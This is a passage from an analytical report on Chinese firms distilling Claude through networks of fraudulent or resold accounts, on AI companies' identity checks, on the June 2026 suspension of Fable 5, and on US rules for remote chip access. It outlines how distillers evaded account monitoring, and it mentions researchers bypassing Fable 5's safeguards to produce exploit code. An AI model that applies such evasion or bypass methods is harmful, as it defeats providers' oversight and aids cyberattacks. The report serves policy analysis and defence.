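DeepSeek's accounts showed identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic took this as a sign that someone was spreading work across them to get more done and avoid detection. Moonshot was harder to catch because its hundreds of accounts were of several types and reached Claude by different routes.

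Shared cards and matching hours can show that accounts belong together without showing who runs them. Anthropic identified the companies mostly from metadata. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the requests with the company's published product plans. Anthropic has "high confidence" in these conclusions, but outsiders cannot check them because it did not publish the underlying records.

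The French banking supervisor recommends a similar search for accounts that resemble a suspicious one. An AI company has one advantage over a bank, because it can read what each customer asked for, while a bank sees a payment's amount and destination and has to guess its purpose.

### Accounts that each did very little

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. For three of them, it gives enough detail to calculate the average activity per account.

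| Company and period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 850 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

A program that writes code might send 850 requests in a day, which is more than anyone would type. One person could easily send as many as the average Xiaomi or Moonshot account did, although some of those accounts may have been much busier than others.

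Moonshot's requests would have looked especially ordinary because many came from real people. According to Anthropic, Moonshot was secretly forwarding its customers' questions to Claude, presenting the replies as the work of its own model, Kimi, and saving at least some of the exchanges for training. An account that passed on six of these questions a day would not have stood out by its wording or volume, so investigators would have needed evidence about the network behind it.

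Records of earlier bans can provide such evidence. In another case in the September report, Anthropic found that a new account's operator had logged in through proxy servers also used by a group of accounts it had already banned. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. But finding the reseller does not show which of its customers are distilling. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

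### How much Anthropic caught, and how late

These cases support the argument for monitoring, because Anthropic found the campaigns from the accounts' behavior. Checking identities one account at a time would not have revealed a pattern across accounts.

But Anthropic caught the February campaigns only after millions of exchanges. Its best result was with MiniMax, whose campaign it detected while requests were still coming in and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its requests to that version within 24 hours. Anthropic does not say how many of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges had occurred before it noticed the campaign, or how soon it acted.

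The number of campaigns Anthropic missed is unknown, and even the ones it found were hard to measure. In June, it told two US senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. By September, it had counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. The extra 122 million would have taken about six weeks even at Alibaba's peak rate, so the June count probably missed some of them.

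The figures for DeepSeek raise a similar doubt. The February report attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, a number Alibaba would have reached in little more than an hour at its peak rate. In July, Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek more than 12.1 million exchanges made over 14 days. DeepSeek may have greatly expanded its campaign, or Anthropic may have found only a small part of it the first time.

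Bans did not necessarily stop a campaign either. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to work out which organisation is behind a group of accounts so that it can act against the accounts together.

OpenAI also bans whole networks. In November it said it was removing thousands or even tens of thousands of linked accounts a week, and that the rate had risen over the summer, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). The increase could mean that OpenAI was getting better at finding accounts, or that distillers were replacing them faster. Banning a whole network also makes a mistake more harmful, since an honest customer may share a network address or a payment card with someone who is breaking the rules.

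### Making the answers less useful

By October, Anthropic was reporting better results from a combination of bans and other measures. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that new measures cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. That estimate depends on Anthropic correctly identifying who is distilling.

Several of the measures protect Claude's reasoning, which it writes out before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news summary of the October post, reports that a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a set of programming problems, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries of it. Distillers can therefore still learn a good deal from the summaries.

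Such a measure works no matter who holds the account, so Anthropic does not first have to discover that an account is rented or fake. But it offers little protection when a customer needs only a few ordinary answers to do harm.

Anthropic also uses software to recognise and block attempts to extract the reasoning. The software wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, but that could still be up to 10,000 in every 10 million. Blocking one request by mistake, like the single-payment holds that Thai banks learned to use, does much less damage than closing an account. But since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, so customers may have to pay for requests it blocked by mistake.

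Detection has become faster in at least some cases. 许 reports that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts over distillation, some less than two hours after an attack began. It also gave up what it called meaningful revenue by turning away requests amounting to trillions of tokens. An AI company that ignores distillers keeps collecting their money, much as a British bank once lost little when a scam payment reached one of its accounts. Anthropic still has a competitive reason to act, because distillers are training rival models. It may have less reason to pursue a paying customer who harms only other people.

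### What "fraudulent" covers

Anthropic called all 24,000 accounts in its February report "fraudulent". The companies broke its terms of service and its regional restrictions, which excluded customers in China. But Anthropic did not say whose names were on the accounts or how many were rented.

The September report describes resellers that open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, and that also use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. A good check at account opening should stop the false identities but not the use of stolen keys. Neither method involves an account holder who willingly lends an account.

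The distillation campaigns are therefore poor evidence of how often rented accounts defeat identity checks, though they are better evidence that Anthropic can link accounts without knowing how the controller got them. Matching hours of activity suggest a common controller whether the names on file are real or invented. The method might work less well on rented accounts, because holders with their own cards and ordinary histories have less in common with one another.

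Anthropic's response still included checks at account opening. In February it tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it described as the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

Two cases in the September report are harder for either kind of check to catch. In one, according to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a resale service through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. The service sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not to MiniMax's own, and Anthropic concluded that the service's purpose was to collect customers' conversations for training. The arrangement resembles a nominee company in banking, although Anthropic does not say in whose names the service's Claude accounts were held.

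SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. In May, Qian could not confirm that such a trade existed. Buying records doesn't require a Claude account, so monitoring accounts for signs of distillation would not reveal the purchase. SenseTime also used Claude to write the software that processed the records, which may be how Anthropic found out.

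### The American accusations and the Chinese replies

Other American companies reported similar activity. In February, OpenAI told a US House committee that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil its models (Defense One, 2026). Google's threat intelligence team had documented an increase in attempts against its Gemini models over the previous year, according to Just Security.

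The White House took up the accusation on 23 April in a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. He wrote that foreign groups, mainly in China, were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. He named no companies. AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that the government planned to work with American AI companies to identify the activity. The day before the memo, a House committee approved a bill to create a public list of those responsible and allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

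NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published on 8 September, accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Anthropic's September report covers all of them except StepFun, and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime. The two lists are not fully independent, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities.

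The agencies write in the advisory that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. This error does not disprove the general accusation, but it is a reason to be cautious about the advisory's more detailed claims.

The advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI is more useful on detection, where it recommends watching for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that immediately run at their limit, and traffic on the scale of a whole enterprise. A programmer with a deadline might also use a new account heavily on its first day, so these signs justify a closer look more than an automatic ban.

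The agencies also want AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers of access to compare what they see. The accused companies spread their requests over several providers, so each provider may see too little to recognise a campaign. Banks have the same difficulty tracing stolen money that passes through accounts at different banks.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The Chinese embassy called the White House's claims in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

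China's Ministry of Commerce responded more fully to the September advisory. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. The spokesperson added that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

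The ministry has a point about distillation itself. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an analysis of the February report, describes most distillation as fairly benign, although it can help a company catch up quickly in a particular skill. But the ministry's reply did not address the alleged use of false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys, which would be fraud whatever the controller wanted from the model.

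## Identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the order to exclude foreign nationals

OpenAI and Anthropic ask only some customers for identity documents, whereas banks check everyone. The table shows what each company asks for. Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for vetted computer-security specialists.

| Check | Who may face it | What they provide | Stated occasions for a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
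| OpenAI organisation verification | Developers who want certain models or features | Business records, photo ID (possibly with a selfie), or both | None |
| OpenAI Daybreak for individuals | People who want fewer refusals in security work | Photo ID and a physical security key | Lapsed security settings, or a fault at OpenAI |
| OpenAI Daybreak for companies | Companies that want the same or more | Company details, intended use and the applicant's ID | OpenAI may demand more documents at any time |
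| Anthropic identity verification | Some Claude users | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie | None |
| Anthropic's commercial terms | API and other business customers | Whatever Anthropic reasonably requests | Any reasonable request |

Neither company gives a schedule for routine re-verification.

### OpenAI's check on developers

OpenAI began verifying developers' organisations in April 2025, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Organisations that passed could use more advanced models. Each identity document could verify one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now limits each person to verifying one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block access after further attempts.

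For rented accounts, this limit probably matters more than the accuracy of the document check. A reseller who wants 50 verified organisations needs 50 willing people and can use each only once. The limit should make verified organisations more expensive, though it does not stop any of the 50 from passing.

In the business check, a company may have to give its legal name, address, tax number and intended use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI can compare these details with official registers and may ask the applicant to prove that the company authorised the application. The published requirements do not include the names of the company's owners, which a bank would have to collect, although OpenAI may look into the owners during its risk screening. OpenAI does not say that other employees must show documents once the company has passed the check.

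An organisation that fails the check keeps the access it already had, so the check restricts particular products, and organisations can be customers without passing it. OpenAI also occasionally asks other users for a government ID to show that they are eligible for its services, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* allows no exceptions.

### Vetted access to cyber capabilities

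A model that can find security flaws helps both people who repair software and people who attack it, so OpenAI's ordinary models refuse some requests. OpenAI relaxes these refusals for approved customers in two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red gives organisations specialised models for authorised break-in tests, and individuals cannot apply for it.

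Individuals who want Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the identity check ties the account to a real person, while the key protects later logins. The key stores a secret that a thief cannot easily copy or obtain through a fake website.

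A physical key is a strong defence against hijacking. It is weaker against renting, because a willing account holder can hand over the key as easily as a bank card. But the key can only be in one place at a time, which may make it harder to share one account among many strangers.

OpenAI withdraws an individual's approval if the required security settings lapse, and that person must then repeat the identity check, according to its troubleshooting guide. Renting out an account without changing those settings does not trigger a new check, so OpenAI would have to notice the rental from how the account is used.

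Companies accept stricter terms, which appear in English on *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, the Lithuanian version of OpenAI's company application page. Only the company's personnel may use the access, and the company may not share or sell it without OpenAI's written consent. The company must report material changes to the information it gave. It is responsible for everything done with its approved credentials, and the usual contractual limits on its liability do not apply. Like Britain's refund rule for banks, this liability gives the company a financial reason to watch who is using its accounts.

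Developers also may not use Daybreak for customers or other outsiders, although they may build an app on an ordinary OpenAI model and serve thousands of strangers. Traffic that looks like a public app is therefore a warning sign on a Daybreak project but may be legitimate on an ordinary API key. For one specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also requires API requests to come from approved network addresses, so a stolen or rented key should be of little use elsewhere.

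OpenAI does not treat the identity check as sufficient. It writes in *Request Daybreak Access* that the extra information it collects is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and works alongside its other safeguards.

### Anthropic's checks and account terms

Anthropic introduced photo-ID checks for some Claude users in April 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* describes only in broad terms when these checks happen. Anthropic may ask for ID when a user tries to use certain capabilities, during routine "integrity checks", or as part of other safety and compliance measures. The user must present a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an outside company that OpenAI also uses, carries out the check.

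Anthropic can request this check after months of use, so it could interrupt a rented account if the holder is no longer willing to help. But if Anthropic saw no identity document when the account opened, it has no earlier photo to compare with the new one. A successful check then shows that a real person is willing to put their name to the account now, but not who has been using it.

Anthropic's new privacy policy, in force since 8 July 2026, describes the data the company may collect when it verifies a user's age or identity. CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users* lists images of documents, dates of birth, ID numbers, photographs or videos, and facial geometry templates (measurements of a face). The policy does not specify what triggers a check. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the changes apply only to the Free, Pro and Max consumer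 plans, not to Team or Enterprise plans or the API.

Anthropic can still check API customers, because its *Commercial Terms of Service* require them to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and how they use the service. The clause would let Anthropic ask a suspected reseller whom it serves, much as a bank can ask about a payment that is unusual for the customer. But it only gives Anthropic a right to ask, and the terms do not specify which customers will be asked or what evidence they must provide.

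Both companies prohibit account rental. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid it for subscribers, and business customers may not resell the service without Anthropic's approval. OpenAI's services agreement bars customers from buying, selling or transferring API keys. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, apparently an earlier contract, also banned leasing access to an account. A customer who breaks these rules can lose the account.

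### The ban on companies with excluded owners

In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies controlled by owners in regions it does not serve, wherever the companies operate. The ban includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. If a Beijing company owns 60% of a firm in Singapore, the firm may not use Claude even if all its staff live in Singapore.

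An identity check on the employee who opens the account cannot show whether the firm is eligible, because her passport doesn't show who owns her employer. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how it would check ownership. American banks ask companies about their owners, using a lower threshold of 25%, but may generally accept the answers they are given.

Indirect ownership can also be ambiguous. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a firm in Singapore. Multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese company 36% of the firm, which is below the threshold. But the Chinese company controls the holding company, which controls the firm. Anthropic's broader ban on companies subject to control from excluded regions would probably cover this case, though the announcement gives no method for calculating an indirect stake.

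The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, citing the Financial Times, named Alibaba among the companies the ban could affect. Anthropic says Alibaba was using thousands of Claude accounts the following year. The ban gave Anthropic a clear reason to close such accounts, but the company still had to find them.

### The order of 12 June 2026

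Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department.

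The government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic objected that the vulnerabilities were minor and that less capable public models could find them too.

The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic had introduced a photo-ID check two months earlier, but most users had never gone through it.

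Around 18 June, some reports wrongly claimed that Fable 5 was back, with mandatory identity checks and nationality controls. Tech Jacks Solutions, which had carried the story, withdrew it on 22 June in *Reports of Identity Checks and Nationality Controls on Fable 5 Are Unconfirmed* (2026). Both models were still offline on that date.

On 26 June, the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

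The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic accepted several security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and to share information about misuse. The government had first restricted who could use the models, but the settlement focused on what the models would do for any user, and none of the commitments Anthropic announced involved checking users' nationality.

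### What a nationality check would have shown

If Anthropic had asked every account holder for proof of nationality, an American passport would have been good evidence for someone using her own account, but a driving licence usually would not. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that in most states a licence does not show citizenship, and that foreign nationals living in the country on a visa can get one. Anthropic accepts licences for its identity check, so it might have had to ask even users it had already verified for further proof.

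A foreign passport might also have failed to show whether the order applied to its holder. Tech Jacks Solutions took the order to include permanent residents (green-card holders), but American export rules ordinarily treat them much like citizens. If the usual rules applied, Anthropic would also have needed to see immigration documents. It could not have relied on location, because the order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States.

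Company accounts would have been harder to check. Suppose an American software firm has 200 programmers who use Claude, 30 of whom are foreign nationals. Anthropic could not identify those 30 by checking the passport of the manager who opened the account. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised companies to establish which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates could reach the models, even indirectly. Employers can do this better than Anthropic because they have staff records. Anthropic would then depend on the employer's answer, as banks depend on companies to name their owners.

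An app's users are even further removed from the identity check. The developer of the homework helper might be an American company with an American founder, but some of its ten thousand pupils would probably be foreign nationals. The developer may have their email addresses but is unlikely to have copies of their passports. To comply, it would have had to ask children for proof of nationality or switch to another model. Greenberg Traurig also warned about company systems that send work to a model automatically, through which a foreign employee might use Fable 5 without logging in to Claude.

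If an American had rented her account to a stranger abroad, the check could have misled Anthropic. Her passport would have been genuine and her selfie would have matched it, so Anthropic would have recorded the account as American while a foreign national used it.

The check would still have made such accounts harder to obtain. Dealers reportedly pay people in Africa and Latin America to complete identity checks. Those people would no longer have qualified, so dealers would have needed to recruit Americans, who would probably have charged more. An American who knowingly gave a foreign national access to a controlled model might also have broken export law, and that risk could have deterred some people.

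Even a perfect check would have been a crude way to prevent the harm the government feared. Anthropic wrote that the model had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the foreign nationals among them were extremely unlikely to be planning cyberattacks. An American who knew the Amazon technique could have kept using it.

### Objections to collecting identity documents

Anthropic published its new privacy policy on 8 June, four days before the order, and many users connected the two. Some suspected that the company would admit only people who could prove American citizenship. Others feared that a few technology companies would decide who could use essential online services. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at Anthropic, replied that the change applied "only to a small subset of users" and had nothing to do with Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The checks began in April, which supports his second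 point. The policy still allows Anthropic to check more people in the future.

Persona also drew objections. Gizmodo reports that researchers found the company checking users' biometric data against government watchlists, and that the chat service Discord then dropped plans to use Persona for age checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* raised concerns about the facial templates in particular.

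Anthropic says it collects the minimum it needs and does not train its models on identity data. Persona stores the images, encrypts data in transit and in storage, and must delete the images on a schedule Anthropic sets. Anthropic can view the images when necessary, for instance to review an appeal, but does not keep copies.

These protections are useful but leave gaps. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who a user is, but Persona may also use it to improve its own fraud prevention. Anthropic will hand over data in response to valid legal demands, so its promises do not protect users worried about government access. Its help page does not specify how long Persona keeps the images. Checking more people also puts more data at risk, which is a reason to limit the checks even if the security is good.

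Some honest people cannot pass the identity checks. Anthropic and OpenAI reject digital identity cards and photocopies, which excludes anyone whose only valid document is on a phone. OpenAI accepts documents only from supported countries and does not offer Daybreak everywhere, so a security researcher in an excluded country may have a legitimate use for Daybreak but no way to apply. OpenAI says people who fail can keep using the products they already have. This makes a refusal much less harmful than a frozen bank account, but it does not help someone who needs the restricted capability for work.

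Repeat checks can also exclude people who passed the first time. In August 2026, a fault in OpenAI's verification process led the company to withdraw Daybreak Blue from some individuals and ask them to apply again. One user wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, that he had been approved for more than a month and was then judged ineligible when he reapplied. A notice in another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, described the affected group as "a limited set of users". Some of them may have been ineligible all along, but OpenAI's support staff could not explain or change decisions.

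OpenAI apologised for the fault but still required the affected users to qualify under its current rules. Anthropic offers more help to people who fail its identity check. They can try again with another document and then ask its staff to review the case. Users can also appeal an account ban.

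## Rented computing power: the American rule of November 2026

A developer that cannot access a leading model can rent AI chips in a data centre and train or run its own model. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has limited how much computing power data centres abroad may supply to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule applies according to where the customer, or the company at the top of its corporate group, has its headquarters, whereas Anthropic's order in June depended on each user's nationality.

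### Earlier proposals to identify compute customers

In October 2023, the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government make compute providers follow KYC rules modelled on those for banks. The government would set a threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers, and providers would identify customers above it, keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while a seller cannot easily take back a chip.

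Heim and other colleagues developed the idea in their 2024 paper on cloud companies. They proposed that providers secure the systems they host, keep records that governments can use, verify what customers are doing, and act against customers who break the rules.

The Commerce Department had proposed a similar rule in January 2024, which would have required American cloud providers, and foreign companies that resell their services, to identify foreign customers and their beneficial owners. It would also have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule when the administration changed in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty, but not an earlier order behind the identity checks. The November 2026 rule amends a different set of regulations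 and does not bring the 2024 proposal into force.

### Lawful rental and concealed control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Those controls covered the chips themselves. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power over a network. On that reading, a Chinese company that needed a licence to buy a chip could lawfully rent the same chip in Malaysia without one.

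Chinese companies used this route on a large scale. *AI*, a newsletter post (Parekh, 2026), relays a Wall Street Journal investigation that found giant Malaysian data centres had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. In November 2025 the Journal had described one such arrangement, in which the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips after lining up INF Tech, a Shanghai company, as the customer. Indosat knew who would use the chips, so this was neither a rented account nor a nominee arrangement. An identity check would have confirmed that the customer was INF Tech, and the rental could still have gone ahead.

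The evidence of concealment is weaker. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A Megaspeed executive reportedly helped to broker $12 billion of deals with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). These suspicions are unproven and mainly concern where the chips went, whereas a hidden rental customer can use chips that never leave the data centre.

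Trade figures have the same limitation. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. They note that China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. This is partly because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a server sent through Malaysia counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. Servers that took such routes were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests that many contained AI chips, but the average can't show which shipments were illegal. Nanos and colleagues, whose firm sells data on this market, also leave out chips that stay in Malaysia for customers to use remotely.

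Before November 2026, a Chinese company had little legal reason to use a nominee to hide its identity when it rented chips abroad. Now its real name can trigger a licence requirement, so the lack of well-documented cases is poor evidence of how common concealment will be.

### What the rule requires

The new restriction is in section 744.24 of the US export regulations. It applies to the chips, which remain subject to American law after they leave the country, and not directly to the act of logging in. In outline, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes a licence necessary when all of the following are true:

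1. Someone exports advanced AI chips, sends them on from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country.
2. That person has "knowledge" that the chips are for a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a covered company.
3. The covered company, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China.

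The data centre can be anywhere. BIS considers licence applications case by case and exempts the commercial systems that online shops and social media companies use to make recommendations.

Step 1 also covers some changes of use, which matters because data centres often find new customers after their chips arrive. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys chips to serve local banks and later rents them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI company. The operator needs a licence if the subsidiary's access is above the threshold, even though the chips have not moved. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this applies even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original export. Putting the chips in a foreign-made server does not remove the restriction either.

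Operators that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to keep serving them. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat to a business that needs a steady supply of American chips.

In US export law, "knowledge" includes an awareness that something is highly probable, which officials can infer when a company ignores facts or deliberately avoids learning them. BIS's general guidance has long told exporters not to "self-blind", that is, not to discourage customers from giving them unwelcome information. An operator therefore takes a legal risk if it never asks who owns a customer because it fears losing the business. It is in a much stronger position if it asks sensible questions and receives convincing false answers.

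A data centre operator's duty to get a licence depends on what it knows, so it has a reason to investigate until its efforts look adequate, but less reason to develop better ways of finding well-hidden customers. Britain's refund rule gives banks a different incentive, because a bank must pay even if it could not have spotted the mule.

BIS also requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on customers, which must cover any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the restricted countries. This goes further than American banks' checks on company owners, but how much further will depend on what BIS accepts as robust.

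Another difference is that a bank looks for a person, while an operator applying the test in section 744.24 looks for a parent company and its headquarters. Suppose a Chinese citizen who lives in Singapore owns and runs a software company there. A bank would record him as the beneficial owner. The headquarters test alone would probably not cover his company, because it has no parent and its management is in Singapore. If he held the shares on behalf of a company in Shanghai, the paperwork would look the same, but he would be a nominee, and the operator would have to find out whom he answers to.

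A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers chips more likely than normal to be diverted from these countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports.

### How many chips reach the threshold

The volume of computing power becomes "significant" when it exceeds 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a measure of a chip's speed in US export rules. The formula is:

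TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (number of bits in each operation)

The factor of 2 is there because multiplying and adding count as two operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform about 495 trillion multiply-and-add operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800.

A customer would reach the threshold of 12,000,000 with about 760 H100s, each of which has a TPP of 15,800. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so fewer of them would be needed.

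DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million hours of chip time to train V3, the model it released in December 2024. It used H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. Training V3 on 760 of these chips would take about five months. The threshold is therefore low enough to cover serious AI development, but far above what a university laboratory or a small software company would usually rent.

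TPP measures speed, not the total work done. A customer that uses 400 chips for ten months can do roughly as much computing as one that uses 800 for five, but only the second has access above the threshold. The rule therefore limits how fast a covered company can work at one data centre more than it limits what the company can eventually train.

Operators must add together the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in Jakarta. Each site supplies 6,320,000 TPP, which is below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is 12,640,000 TPP and the rule applies. If they are unlinked and belong to unrelated operators, each operator counts only its own chips and may not know about the others.

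### Five customers with 160 chips each

Suppose instead that five companies each rent 160 H100s at the same data centre. Each company has 2,528,000 TPP, about a fifth of the threshold, and together they have 12,640,000.

Whether the operator must add them together depends on who the companies are and on how BIS counts. In its summary of the rule, BIS refers to computing power for "companies" with headquarters in the restricted countries, which suggests adding up all such customers at a data centre. Elsewhere it refers to access for "an entity", which could mean a separate count for each customer or corporate group. Morrison Foerster applies the threshold to access at a data centre or across linked ones, and suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they provide to covered customers from the rest. Its approach fits the first reading better, but the firm also lists how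 to add up the computing power as a key issue for companies to raise with BIS.

The two readings give different results in only one of these four cases:

| The five customers | If all covered customers count together | If each corporate group counts separately |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiaries of one Chinese company | Above the threshold | Above the threshold |
| Five unrelated Chinese companies | Above the threshold | Below the threshold |
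| Five independent Singapore companies | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| Five Singapore companies secretly acting for one Chinese company | Above, if the operator knows | Above, if the operator knows |

A shared parent company is decisive only on the second reading. On the first, the operator needs to know whether each customer is covered, and five unrelated Chinese companies exceed the threshold just as five subsidiaries of a single Chinese company do.

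Neither reading helps the operator tell the last two rows apart. In both rows, five companies with Singapore addresses and genuine directors sign separate contracts for modest amounts of computing power. Identity checks on the directors would not reveal who is behind the nominee companies, and the companies' declared ownership probably would not either.

Many intermediaries sublet computing power openly. A Singapore cloud company, for example, might rent 800 chips in its own name and sublet them to dozens of customers. It is not a nominee, because renting out computing power is its real business, but some of its customers may be Chinese. The rule covers "indirect" access, so the data centre operator must check more than where the intermediary is headquartered. It may have to rely on the intermediary to identify the final customers, much as an AI company relies on an app's developer to know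 who uses the app.

### What an operator can observe

An operator can calculate how much TPP a customer rents without looking at the customer's data. The contract and the bill show how many chips of each type the customer rents, and the operator multiplies each number by the TPP of that type and adds the results. This is much easier than deciding whether a bank transfer is suspicious or whether a request to Claude is part of a distillation campaign, but learning who the chips are for is difficult.

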